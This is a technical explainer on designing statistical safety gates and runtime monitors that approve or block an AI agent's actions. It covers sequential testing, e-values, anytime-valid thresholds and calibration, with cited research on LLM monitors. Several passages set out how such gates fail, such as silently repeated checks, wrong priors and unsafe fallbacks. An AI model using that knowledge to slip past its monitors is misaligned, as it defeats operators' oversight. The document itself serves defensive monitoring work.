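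With the costs above and no deadline, solving the equation numerically gives thresholds of about 0.21% and 81%. Starting from a 2% probability of harm, the gate approves after three straight passes and blocks after three straight flags. After two flags, the probability of harm is 50%, and the gate still runs another check. The action can't do any damage in the meantime because it is on hold. Blocking at that point would stop an acceptable action half the time, at a cost of 20, while another check costs 1. If holding the action were harmful, the cost of a check would have to include that harm.

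Under this rule, the gate runs 3.9 checks on average and its total expected cost is 4.9, of which only about 1.0 comes from mistakes and the rest from checks. This matches a general result in Herman Chernoff's 1973 survey, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*. As the cost per observation, c, approaches zero, sampling makes up nearly all of the expected cost, and the average number of observations approaches −log c divided by the KL divergence. Chernoff notes that c should be measured relative to the cost of a wrong decision. With c at 1/1,000, the formula gives 8.7 checks for an acceptable action, more than twice the true number, largely because it doesn't account for how unlikely harm was at the start.

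### The next check and the ones after it

Chernoff reports that backward induction has worked on only a few rather simple problems, so experimenters often use a shortcut. They ask whether they would run one more experiment if it had to be the last. He says this often seems to work, but people seldom compare it with the best procedure.

In the example, the short cut stops too early. Two passes lower the probability of harm to 0.23%. Even if a third check flagged the action, the probability would rise only to 1.6%, and approving would still have a slightly lower expected loss than blocking. If the third check were the last, it therefore couldn't change the decision. But a flag would lead the gate to run further checks, which could expose a harmful action. In the full solution, continuing has an expected loss of 2.14, compared with 2.26 for approving immediately. The difference is small for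 one action, but a gate that always used the short cut would approve 9% of harmful actions after two straight passes.

Money already spent on checks should not affect the decision to run another. *The sequential probability ratio test* points out that the price of the first n − 1 observations can't be recovered, so the next one may be worth buying even if the total then exceeds the cost of any mistake. If a gate has already spent 20 checking an ambiguous payment, that spending is no reason to stop, though a good rule should rarely spend that much.

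The reason for stopping doesn't affect the final choice either. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) shows that the calculation doesn't need the stopping rule once the results are known. If the gate runs out of time after one flag and one pass, the probability of harm is 4.5%, the same as if it had planned to run two checks. The 4.5% figure depends on the 2% prior and the flag rates being correct.

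### A deadline moves the thresholds

When the gate has a deadline, the value of a check depends on how many more the gate could still run. The operator works out this value backwards from the deadline, when the gate must approve or block.

| Checks still available | Approve below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.43% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 29% |
| No deadline | 0.21% | 81% |

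As fewer checks remain, both thresholds move toward 2.0%, the probability of harm at which approving and blocking have the same expected loss. The upper threshold moves more. An action flagged by its first check has a 12.5% chance of being harmful. If two more checks are available, the gate should hold the action, because two passes could still lower that probability enough to approve it. If only one is available, the gate should block the action immediately, because a single pass would lower the probability only to 4.5%, which is still too high to approve.

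Fixed thresholds therefore waste checks near a deadline, because a gate that kept the no-deadline thresholds would run its final check on actions it would block whatever the result.

### Choosing among unequal checks

A real gate can usually choose among several checks, such as a small model, a larger one, a trial run in a sandbox, or a person. In 1959, Chernoff proposed picking the check that best confirms whatever currently looks true. If the evidence suggests that an action is acceptable, the gate runs the check with the highest KL divergence for acceptable actions. If the action looks harmful, it runs the one with the highest KL divergence for harmful actions. When the checks differ in price, the gate compares their KL divergence per unit of price.

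This can favour a check that raises many false alarms. Suppose a second model costs the same to run as the first but flags 30% of acceptable actions and 95% of harmful ones. Because it misses so few harmful actions, a pass from it is strong evidence, dividing the likelihood ratio by 14 instead of 3. It supplies 1.50 units of evidence per check on acceptable actions, compared with the first model's 0.79, and 0.96 on harmful actions, compared with 1.03. The gate should therefore use the second model while an action looks acceptable and the first when it looks harmful. For acceptable actions, this reduces the lower bound on the average number of checks from 5.3 to 2.8.

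An action might also cause different kinds of harm, such as leaking data, deleting files or spending money, and a check that detects leaks well may miss deletions. Under Chernoff's rule, the gate picks the check, or mixture of checks, that gives the most evidence against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. If a leak detector can't detect deletions, ten passes from it don't make a deletion any less likely, so the eleventh check should be of another type.

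Chernoff proved that his rule approaches the lowest possible expected loss as the penalty for each observation approaches zero, at first only for a finite number of possible states of the world. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the proof to infinitely many. Neither result offers much assurance for a gate that runs five checks because, as Meeter, Pirie and Blot point out in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, letting the penalty approach zero in effect allows large samples. Their simulations, which included finding the single odd coin in a group, compared Chernoff's rule with one by George Box and William Hill that picks the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. By Chernoff's own account, the Box–Hill rule did better when error rates were around 5%. Chernoff's rule gives its first guess about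 the truth as much weight as a later one based on plenty of data, so it can use its early observations on experiments that reveal little.

The error limits in the example are in this range. An operator with a handful of checks can avoid the problem by solving the Bellman equation directly, with one extra term for each type of check. Chernoff's rule is more useful as a guide to which checks are worth having.

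### Two language models are almost enough

Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models that differ in accuracy, price and speed. Their examples include deciding whether an agent's action is safe enough to take. The system queries one model at a time, updates the probability of each answer, and stops when one answer's probability reaches 1 − α. Here α is the tolerated chance that the final decision is wrong, whether it allows or blocks the action, so it differs from the false block rate used elsewhere in the example. The system tries to minimize the total cost of the queries plus a penalty for waiting.

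They first show that any policy must gather about log(1/α) units of evidence, whichever answer is true. If the true answer were known, the cheapest policy would query only the model with the lowest cost per unit of evidence for that answer. There are two possible answers, so at most two models are needed. The actual policy doesn't know the truth, so it queries the model suited to whichever answer is currently more probable. As α shrinks, the number of queries to the wrong model stays bounded on average, so their extra cost becomes negligible compared with the total.

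A strictly optimal policy can be much more complicated. Li and colleagues construct cases in which it almost always uses every available model. The models' negative answers in these cases differ in strength, and the best model to use next is always the one whose negative answer would be just strong enough to end the test. Working out such a policy for many models is impractical, and the simpler policy performs nearly as well when the required confidence is high.

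Using only one model can cost much more than using two. In one example, two models have the same price and speed, but each supplies five times as much evidence for one answer as for the other, and they favor opposite answers. The best single model costs three times as much as the pair if the waiting penalty is proportional to time, and thirteen times as much if the penalty grows with the square of the time. A second model is worth adding only if it gives cheaper or faster evidence than the first for at least one answer. Otherwise, the gate can use the first model alone.

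The researchers measured how well 18 language models judged whether proposed solutions to 1,084 university mathematics problems were correct. They then simulated hundreds of thousands of decisions and compared the two-model policy with a numerical benchmark that could use all 18 models. The policy's extra cost over the benchmark was largest when the required confidence was low. It fell to a few percent when the required confidence was higher and the waiting penalty was proportional to time.

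The simulation drew every answer independently from the model's measured accuracy, as though asking a model again about the same solution produced a fresh opinion. The policy's theoretical guarantee also depends on this independence, which the simulation assumes and so cannot test. The researchers also treat each model's accuracy as known and the same for every question, although subtle errors are presumably harder to spot than obvious ones. The simulation supports only the narrower claim that two well-chosen models are nearly as good as 18 when these assumptions hold.

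The stopping rule is also a poor fit for a gate because the system stops before running any checks if the starting probability of one answer is already above 1 − α. If α is 1% and one action in 200 is harmful, it would approve every action unchecked.

### The most expensive check

A human review is another check with its own error rates and duration. If a reviewer flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of acceptable ones, one review supplies about three and a half times as much evidence as one model check. But a two-minute review takes a hundred times as long as a GPT-4o verdict in the NEXUS tests, so under Chernoff's rule the gate would never call the reviewer and would run four more model checks instead.

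Few operators would accept that conclusion, which depends on wrongly treating each new verdict as independent. Once a model has judged an action several times, another verdict from the same model adds little. A person can look up who owns a file or phone the contractor, so the main reason for human review is access to different evidence. A reviewer who reads only the plan the model read may not add enough to justify the review.

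Deadlines strengthen the case for using a human reviewer. With the costs used above, sending every action straight to the reviewer leaves an expected loss of 1.4 per action, not counting the review itself. The full sequence of model checks has a total cost of 4.9, so the reviewer is better only if a review costs less than 3.5. If there is time for only one check, the model's total cost rises to 8.96, and the reviewer is better at any cost below about 7.6. This assumes that the reviewer can answer before the deadline.

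Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can't be worth more than 20, the cost of a false block, because the gate can always block the action instead. If a review costs 30, the operator should block doubtful actions without review and accept that users will complain. Operators who find that unacceptable have probably set the cost of a false block too low.

Many operators know how many reviews they can run but not how much damage a mistake would do. *Think Short, Defer Smart* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes an agent for this situation. A small model on a local device proposes each action and passes the step to a larger cloud model if it is too uncertain about its choice. The operator sets a minimum average reward and a maximum share of steps that may go to the cloud. The researchers then use a calibration set of past tasks to find thresholds that satisfy both requirements with 90%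 confidence. On three kinds of task, the agent used 43% to 65% less reasoning than versions that only deferred uncertain steps. Reasoning for too long could also make the small model overconfident in a poor action, so that it did not pass the step to the cloud model.

A safety gate would need a different fallback. In this design, if no thresholds pass the statistical tests, the agent never calls the cloud model, which guarantees that it stays within the limit on calls. In a gate, the same fallback would turn off the extra checks even though the operator had failed to show that the system worked without them.

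### Error limits or losses?

The operator can set thresholds in two ways, which produce different gates. The table compares them for the original check, using the same costs as above and assuming that 2% of actions are harmful.

| | Thresholds from error limits | Thresholds from losses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmful actions approved | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Average checks per action | 6.3 | 3.9 |
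| Expected cost per action | 6.8 | 4.9 |

The gate based on losses approves nearly five times as many harmful actions as the operator's 1% limit allows. The calculation is correct. Only two in 100 actions are harmful, so a stricter approval threshold would mean running extra checks on the 98 acceptable ones to examine those two more closely.

The methods based on error limits and on losses are closely related mathematically. Wald and Wolfowitz proved their optimality theorem by showing that the SPRT solves a problem that assigns losses to errors and to each observation. Any pair of error limits therefore implies a view about losses, which the operator can work out. Compared with the gate based on losses, the one based on error limits stops about one more harmful action in every 1,200 actions and uses roughly 3,200 more checks to do it. Those model calls are well worth making if the harmful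 action would delete a customer database, but the limit is too strict if it would only produce a badly formatted email. People who could never agree on the "cost of a false approval" in the abstract may find it easier to decide whether stopping one more harmful action justifies 3,200 checks.

Thresholds set from losses also depend on how much is at stake, unlike a single pair of error limits. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* raises the loss for each mistake from 25 to 100, with a loss of 1.25 per observation, so that the rule requires more data before a decision. A gate could similarly check a large bank transfer more thoroughly than a small one.

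Relying on losses alone can fail when the starting probability of harm is wrong. If the operator believes that one action in 500 is harmful, that probability is 0.20%, which is below the approval threshold of 0.21%. The gate then approves every action without a single check, so its false approval rate is 100%. If 2% of actions are actually harmful, the average loss is 20 per action instead of 4.9, and the gate never collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Error limits prevent this because they apply however rare the operator thinks harm is. Where harm is serious, the operator should therefore set the limit on false approvals first, then use losses to judge whether that limit is justified. An operator who still relies on losses alone should at least run the full set of checks on a random sample of actions, so that the estimate of how often harm occurs doesn't depend on the gate's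 own approvals.

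## Do the guarantees survive continuous monitoring?

A gate's error rates depend on when it stops, and operators don't always stop it as planned. They may change the stopping time because a user asks why a payment is still waiting, a deadline moves, or someone reads the log and decides that the flags already look bad enough. Ordinary statistical tests fail badly when they are stopped this way.

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it is applied once. Repeating it after each new batch of data, and stopping at the first significant result, gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the classical false alarm rates for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data.

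| Looks at a 5% test | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The last row is 100% because random variation eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors. Repeated checking is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

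The fixed-size test in the running example has the same weakness. It runs 11 checks and blocks the action if at least four flag it. Four flags and seven passes give a likelihood ratio of 1.1, yet the test blocks only 1.9% of acceptable actions because it waits for all 11 results. An operator who applied the 1.1 cut-off after every check would block any action flagged on its first or second check, and would block 22% of acceptable actions within 11 checks. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a more extreme case. The best fixed-size test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error limits at 5%, takes 280 tosses and rejects fairness at a ratio of about 0.96. The ratio starts at 1, so anyone applying that cut-off continuously would reject fairness before the first toss.

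### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

The remedy starts with the e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio from one check is an e-value. It is 7 for a flag and 1/3 for a pass, so its expected value for an acceptable action is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1.

Suppose a gambler bets that the action is harmful. She starts with one unit of money and stakes all her wealth on each check, which multiplies it by 7 if the check returns a flag and by 1/3 if it returns a pass. If the action is acceptable, these bets are fair, so she can't expect to gain however long she plays. Her wealth after any number of checks is the product of the e-values, which is the likelihood ratio the gate already computes. When the action is acceptable, her wealth is a test martingale, meaning that it starts at 1, never goes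 negative, and has an expected next value, given everything so far, equal to its present value. The argument below also works if the odds are against her, in which case the process is a supermartingale.

If the bets are fair, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. To see why, suppose she plays at most n rounds and quits as soon as her wealth reaches 20. Staking nothing on the remaining checks is also a fair bet, so her expected final wealth is still 1. Let q be the probability that she reaches 20. She ends with at least 20 if she reaches it and never with less than zero otherwise, so her expected final wealth is at least 20q. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, which gives q ≤ 5%. This holds for every n, so it also holds if the checks never end.

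The general result is Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha, if H0 is true.

The threshold is safe under continuous monitoring because, for an acceptable action, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The ratio can be at 20 or above when the operator stops only if it reached 20 at some point, so the same limit applies whenever the operator stops. The operator can look after every check, stop because a user complained, or continue because the results look odd. The limit also holds for a moment picked from the log afterwards.

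The other half of the guarantee, that the expected wealth is at most 1, holds only at a stopping time, not at a time chosen in hindsight. If an action gets two flags and then five passes, the ratio rises to 49 and then falls to 0.2, so a log that records only the peak exaggerates the evidence. Ramdas and Wang compare this to judging companies by the most they were ever worth. A gate that keeps checking past a threshold should record the current value as well as the peak.

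In the running example, overshoot leaves more than half of the permitted 5% error rate unused, although Ramdas and colleagues say it is often considered a second-order effect.

The proof used the 10% flag rate for acceptable actions but not the 70% rate for harmful ones. If the 70% rate is wrong, the gambler bets badly and the gate catches fewer harmful actions, but the limit on false blocks still holds.

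A second tester can also continue where the first stopped, which is useful for escalation. Ramdas and Wang prove that the new tester may design further observations after seeing the earlier results and multiply the new evidence into the old. Suppose an action has drawn one flag and one pass, for a ratio of 2.3, and the operator then decides to call the human reviewer who flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of acceptable ones. A flag from the reviewer multiplies the ratio by 47.5, raising it to 111, which is enough to block the action even if nobody planned the review in advance. However, the 2% figure must be correct for acceptable actions that have already drawn a flag, and these presumably look suspicious to people too.

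### Restoring the option to approve

Most always-valid tests can only reject. Saha and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that the tester limits only false alarms and the test never stops to accept. This suits a monitor, since there is little reason to accept a run early, but a gate built this way would hold nearly every acceptable action forever.

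A second gambler solves the problem by betting that the action is acceptable. Her wealth triples on a pass and falls to a seventh on a flag. If the action is actually harmful, the expected multiplier is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1, so her bets are fair and Ville's inequality limits her luck as well. After every check, the gate

- blocks the action if the first gambler's wealth, the evidence against "acceptable", has reached 1/alpha = 20,
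- approves it if the second gambler's wealth, the evidence against "harmful", has reached 1/beta = 100,
- runs another check if neither has happened.

The first rule blocks at most 5% of acceptable actions and the second approves at most 1% of harmful ones. *E-valuator* mentions the same swap of hypotheses as a way to control missed detections instead of false alarms.

Each of the two gamblers can have its own full error limit, because an action can't be both acceptable and harmful, so the gate can make only one kind of mistake about it. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) also runs two one-sided tests together, to find out which of two forecasters is better, but it gives each test only half of alpha. If the forecasters are equally good, either test could raise a false alarm, so their chances of doing so add up.

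The second gambler's wealth is the reciprocal of the first's, so the gate approves when the likelihood ratio falls to 1/100. The two gamblers' thresholds are therefore the stricter version of Wald's, which leads to the same decisions as his original formulas in the running example.

The operator can interrupt the checks at any time. Ramdas and Wang describe Wald's aim as a single stopping rule with known error rates, whereas the gamblers' wealth is valid evidence at any stopping time. If a system failure ends the checks early, both error limits still apply as long as the undecided actions stay on hold. But the guarantee doesn't cover an operator who gets impatient and approves an action at a ratio of 1/27, because the second gambler has only 27 of the 100 she needs.

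### Betting against a range of possibilities

In practice, checks don't flag every acceptable action exactly 10% of the time. A more realistic null hypothesis is that the next check flags the action with probability at most 10%, whatever the earlier results were. This limits the conditional event rate without requiring the checks to be independent or have the same flag rate.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, show how to test such claims for any observation between 0 and 1, including flags and many verifier scores. For flags and a 10% limit, the gambler stakes a fraction s of her wealth on each check. A pass multiplies her wealth by 1 − s and a flag multiplies it by 1 + 9s. If the next check flags with probability p, the expected multiplier is 1 − s + 10sp, which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 10%. The likelihood ratio in the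 running example is the special case s = 2/3.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that every test martingale for a known conditional mean has this form, with some choice of stakes. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) similarly finds that, for a single, fully specified null, betting one round at a time loses no power compared with e-processes in general. The operator's main decision is therefore how much to stake.

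A stake of two thirds is best against harmful actions that draw flags 70% of the time, but it can be a poor choice against those that draw flags less often. The table shows the average change per check in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

| Stake | Flag multiplies by | Pass multiplies by | Growth at a 70% flag rate | Growth at a 30% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.33 | +1.03 | −0.19 |
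| 2/9 | 3 | 0.78 | +0.69 | +0.15 |

If checks flag a harmful action only 30% of the time, the large stake loses on average, and roughly half of such actions never reach 20, however many checks the gate runs. With the small stake, they reach 20 after about 20 checks.

The gambler can hedge by putting half of her starting money on each stake. Her total is then the average of the two fortunes, and an average of fair bets is fair. If an action draws five flags spread over twelve checks, the large stake's fortune is 7.7 and the small one's is 41.8. The mixture has 24.8, so the gate blocks the action. The mixture can't fall below half of the better fortune. Making up that factor of two takes less than one extra check at a 70% flag rate, and between four and five at 30%. That delay looks worthwhile for an operator who isn't sure how visible the harm will be. The operator has to fix the split before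 the results arrive, because moving money afterwards to whichever stake did well would make the bet unfair.

Alternatively, the gambler can reset her stake before every check, using the results so far. If the first check returns a flag, she might naively estimate the flag rate at 100% and stake everything. One pass would then leave her with nothing to bet, so she couldn't recover however strong the later evidence was. Ramdas and colleagues call this betting the farm. To avoid it, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the stake at a half or three quarters of the maximum.

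*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive stakes to monitor automated systems. The system comes with a learned risk function that should not rise on average from one step to the next if the safety argument is sound. At each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence by 1 plus the stake times the change in that function, and it raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/alpha. When the researchers connected the monitor to a robot policy and a preset intervention, fewer runs became unsafe, and evaluation and monitoring together took 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means that the safety argument no longer fits what the robot is doing, but it doesn't predict an accident. The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately.

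A single betting game may not be enough when there are several kinds of acceptable action. Suppose a gate uses a leak detector and a deletion detector, and acceptable emails often set off the first while acceptable code edits often set off the second. Bets that are fair for emails may be unfair for edits. The gate can run a separate game against each kind of acceptable action and block only when the lowest wealth across the games reaches 20. The lowest wealth is a general e-process, and it is valid because, whichever kind the action is, it can't exceed the wealth in the game that is fair for that kind.

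The same games can also estimate a rate. Suppose the operator wants to confirm the 10% figure by running checks on actions that people have already judged acceptable. Each possible flag rate gets its own gambler, who bets against it, and the operator drops a rate once its gambler reaches 20. The sets of rates left after each check form a confidence sequence. If the true rate stays constant, the probability that all of these sets contain it is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees 95% coverage only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

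This extra protection makes the range wider. With the simplest formulas in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, an interval computed once after 1,000 checks extends 4.3 percentage points either side of its centre, and the confidence sequence extends about 6.1. The operator needs roughly twice as many checks to get the same precision from the confidence sequence. The paper's betting methods narrow both ranges, especially when the results vary little.

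### The price and the condition

A gate that can stop early often needs little extra data to keep its guarantees under continuous monitoring. Ramdas and Wang tested the fair coin against the 60% coin with always-valid thresholds of 20 and 1/20. The sequential test took about 138 tosses on average with the fair coin and 139 with the biased one, about half the 280 that the fixed test required. With a coin that landed heads 55% of the time, which matches neither hypothesis, it took 235.

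When the checks run to their full length, the first gambler catches slightly fewer harmful actions than the fixed test. By the eleventh check in the running example, she has reached 20 for 98.5% of harmful actions, while the fixed test blocks 99.6%. The fixed test can use its weak cut-off of 1.1 because it is run only once. The gambler needs 20 at every check, but she has already reached it for 49% of harmful actions by the second.

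All these guarantees require the gambler to fix each bet before the observation, and the bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. Fixing the bet includes deciding which results will count. Suppose an operator quietly runs each check twice and records a flag if either verdict is a flag. Acceptable actions are then flagged 19% of the time, and the expected multiplier rises from 1 to 1.6. Within 11 recorded checks, the first gambler reaches 20 for 10% of acceptable actions, twice the permitted rate, although the log looks normal.

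Fairness given the past is harder to ensure. A 10% flag rate across all acceptable actions isn't enough, because the rate must also be at most 10% among acceptable actions that have just been flagged. If the second verdict repeats the first, every acceptable action with one flag gets another, and the gate blocks 10% of all acceptable actions after two checks. Ville's inequality doesn't apply in this case because the second bet isn't fair given the first verdict. As long as the conditional limit holds, the guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each bet before choosing how the evidence is generated.

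### Planned looks in clinical trials

Medical researchers faced the same problem and mostly solved it differently. Pocock reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Testing after every patient was impractical because results could take months and came from several hospitals. Pocock proposed a group-sequential design, in which researchers choose the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter test at each one. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% requires a significance level of 1.58% at each look with five looks, and 1.06% with ten.

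One of Pocock's examples compares two drug combinations for lymphoma over five looks. At the last look, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one treatment and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have been significant at 5% in an ordinary test, but it was not significant at the 1.58% level required with five looks, so Pocock considered it interesting but inconclusive.

Researchers can also divide the permitted error unevenly between looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares Pocock's constant cut-off with O'Brien and Fleming's, which starts very strict and loosens as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks, the first O'Brien-Fleming cut-off is 2.2 times the last. Stopping early takes overwhelming evidence, and the final test stays close to an ordinary one.

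Wald's own test was never widely used in randomised trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test could continue indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. With independent observations, the test does eventually end, but a hospital can't budget for a trial with no maximum length.

Planned looks use the permitted error more fully than Ville's inequality does, because researchers calculate the cut-offs for a known schedule, but they then have to keep to that schedule. If they plan five looks and add more at the same 1.58% level, the false alarm rate rises above 5%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) offers a compromise that tracks the likely result of a planned test of N observations and allows a decision at any point up to N. Researchers still have to set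 N in advance.

A gate with a firm cap of ten checks is much like a trial. Its operator can calculate exact thresholds for those checks and use the part of the allowed error rate that Ville's inequality leaves unused. The operator loses this advantage if the gate might exceed ten checks, for instance because the system retries after a timeout or a user asks for another review. A monitor that watches a run of unknown length has no fixed schedule for calculating thresholds, so always-valid evidence is the more natural choice.

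## What if nobody knows how the evidence behaves for good and bad actions?

So far we have assumed the operator knows that checks flag 10% of acceptable actions and 70% of harmful ones. In practice, someone has to estimate both rates from labelled examples. Suppose a check flags 10 of 100 actions labelled acceptable and 70 of 100 labelled harmful. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18% for acceptable actions and from 60% to 79% for harmful ones. If checks really flag 15% of acceptable actions, the gate blocks 5.6% of them instead of 1.9% and exceeds its limit. If checks flag only 60% of harmful actions, the gate approves 3.0% of them, three times what the operator allowed.

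Flags are easy to model because each kind of action needs only one number, the probability that it is flagged. A verifier that scores every step of a run produces a sequence of scores, and each score may depend on the ones before it. Nobody can write down how probable a given sequence is for a successful run or a failing one. Researchers have tried learning the likelihood ratio from past runs, and they have also tried calibrating a cut-off on the raw score instead.

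### Learning the likelihood ratio

The method in *E-valuator* avoids modelling the two kinds of run separately. It trains a classifier to predict, from the scores so far, whether a run will fail. Bayes' rule then turns the prediction into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (odds of failure given the scores) / (odds of failure before any scores).

Suppose 43% of past runs failed, so the odds of failure start at 0.75. If the classifier gives a run an 80% chance of failing once it has seen the third step, the odds have risen to 4 and the ratio is 4/0.75, or 5.3. Dividing by the starting odds removes the effect of the past failure rate, which the calibrated score in NEXUS could not do.

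Statisticians call this density-ratio estimation. The researchers train a separate logistic regression for each step and give it all the scores up to that step, so it can learn how the scores depend on one another. The length of a run also counts as evidence, because the regression for step ten learns only from runs that lasted at least ten steps.

If the classifier were perfect, the ratio would be a fair bet against a successful run, and by Ville's inequality, halting at 1/alpha would keep the chance of stopping a successful run to at most alpha. An imperfect classifier may make the bets slightly unfair, and then a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees that this chance is at most 5%.

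### A threshold that allows for the classifier's mistakes

*E-valuator* therefore takes the threshold from data as well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled runs at random into two halves, and train the classifiers on one half.
2. Apply them to every successful run in the other half, and record the highest ratio that each run reaches.
3. Sort these maxima and choose one near the top as the threshold.
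4. Halt a new run as soon as its ratio exceeds the threshold.

A successful run causes a false alarm exactly when its highest ratio exceeds the threshold, so one number per run is enough. The scores within a run can depend on one another in any way. A poor classifier will catch fewer failing runs, but the limit on false alarms still holds because the threshold comes from the ratios the classifier actually produces.

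The method must still determine how near the top the threshold should be. Suppose the operator wants to halt at most 4.5% of successful runs, and let q be the level that 4.5% of all successful runs exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below q. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n maxima, it falls below q only if at least k of the maxima do. Each maximum has at most a 95.5% chance of falling below q, so the binomial distribution gives an upper bound on the chance that the threshold is too low. The method picks the smallest k that keeps this bound within a second limit, delta.

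With probability at least 1 − delta, the labelled runs used for calibration yield a threshold that halts at most a share alpha′ of successful runs. In the experiments, alpha′ is nine tenths of the tolerated rate and delta is one tenth of it. For a 5% limit, at least 99.5% of possible calibration sets therefore give a false alarm rate of 4.5% or less. The other sets could give any rate, but the average over all sets stays within 5%. An operator has only one calibration set and can't tell whether its rate is above 4.5%.

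### How many labelled cases this takes

With too few successful runs, even the highest maximum may be too low. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and never halts anything. To avoid this, the operator needs

n ≥ log(delta) / log(1 − alpha′)

successful runs. For a 5% limit on false blocks, divided as in the paper, this comes to 116.

To limit false approvals instead, the operator swaps the two hypotheses and calibrates on harmful cases. A 1% limit divided the same way requires 765 harmful cases. Other ways of dividing either limit would save fewer than five cases. These figures count only the data used to set the threshold. The experiments used an equal number of additional runs to train the classifiers.

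Finding 116 acceptable cases is easy. But if one action in a hundred is harmful, people would have to label about 76,500 actions to find 765 harmful ones. The operator could write harmful cases instead, but the guarantee would then cover only actions that resemble them.

A weaker guarantee requires less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control, which limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose an operator has 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the highest score any of them reached. A twentieth run from the same source is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of all twenty, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) requires 95% confidence that the limit holds, which takes 59 cases for a 5% limit.

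| What the operator is promised | Acceptable cases for 5% false blocks | Harmful cases for 1% false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The limit holds on average over calibration sets | 19 | 99 |
| The limit holds with 95% confidence | 59 | 299 |
| The two-level guarantee, divided as above | 116 | 765 |

The cases have to be independent. Gao treats ten attempts by an agent at the same task as one case, because they share whatever makes that task unusual. An operator who runs 12 tasks ten times each has 12 cases, not 120.

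The minimum of 116 successful runs gives a threshold that works but is very cautious. The threshold has to be the highest maximum among those runs, and a new successful run exceeds it less than 1% of the time on average. With 1,000 runs, the average false alarm rate rises to about 3%, closer to the permitted 5%, and the operator catches more failing runs.

### What the learned ratio achieved

*E-valuator* reports tests on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using two agents that call tools and one model that reasons step by step. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require an agent to combine several pieces of information, with the limit on false alarms set at 40%. Using the verifier's score directly means halting a run once its estimated chance of success drops below 40%.

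| Evidence and threshold | Failing runs halted | Successful runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Learned ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Verifier's score, used directly | 84% | 60% |

Calibrating the threshold kept false alarms within the limit, and the learned ratio caught twice as many failing runs as the raw score did. The variant based on Ville's inequality slightly exceeded the false alarm limit, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio.

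Few operators would accept a 40% limit, though. The verifiers in these tests were weak. Across the six sets, they ranked a random successful run above a random failing one between 59% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With such scores, no choice of thresholds can meet limits of 5% and 1% and still let most runs finish.

Halting runs early also saves computation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% when every run finished. With the monitor, it solved 49% and used 84% of the tokens. The alternatives based on the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left accuracy at 48%. The paper's best result is more convincing, because on one set the monitor kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

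A few hundred labelled runs on MATH were enough to reach this level, though with only 100 the results varied more from one calibration set to another. Replacing logistic regression with another standard classifier made little difference. A better verifier would probably help much more than a better way of estimating the ratio.

### Learning rules instead of using a verifier

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for warning signs in the agent's behavior instead of using a verifier model. They asked a language model to propose conditions such as "three tool calls in a row failed", then varied the numbers and added negations until they had 5,356 conditions. A search program combined these into a set of seven rules that fire often in failing runs and less often in successful ones. One rule fires if the agent has repeated a failed action at least eight times in the last 50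 steps, and another if it had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps ago.

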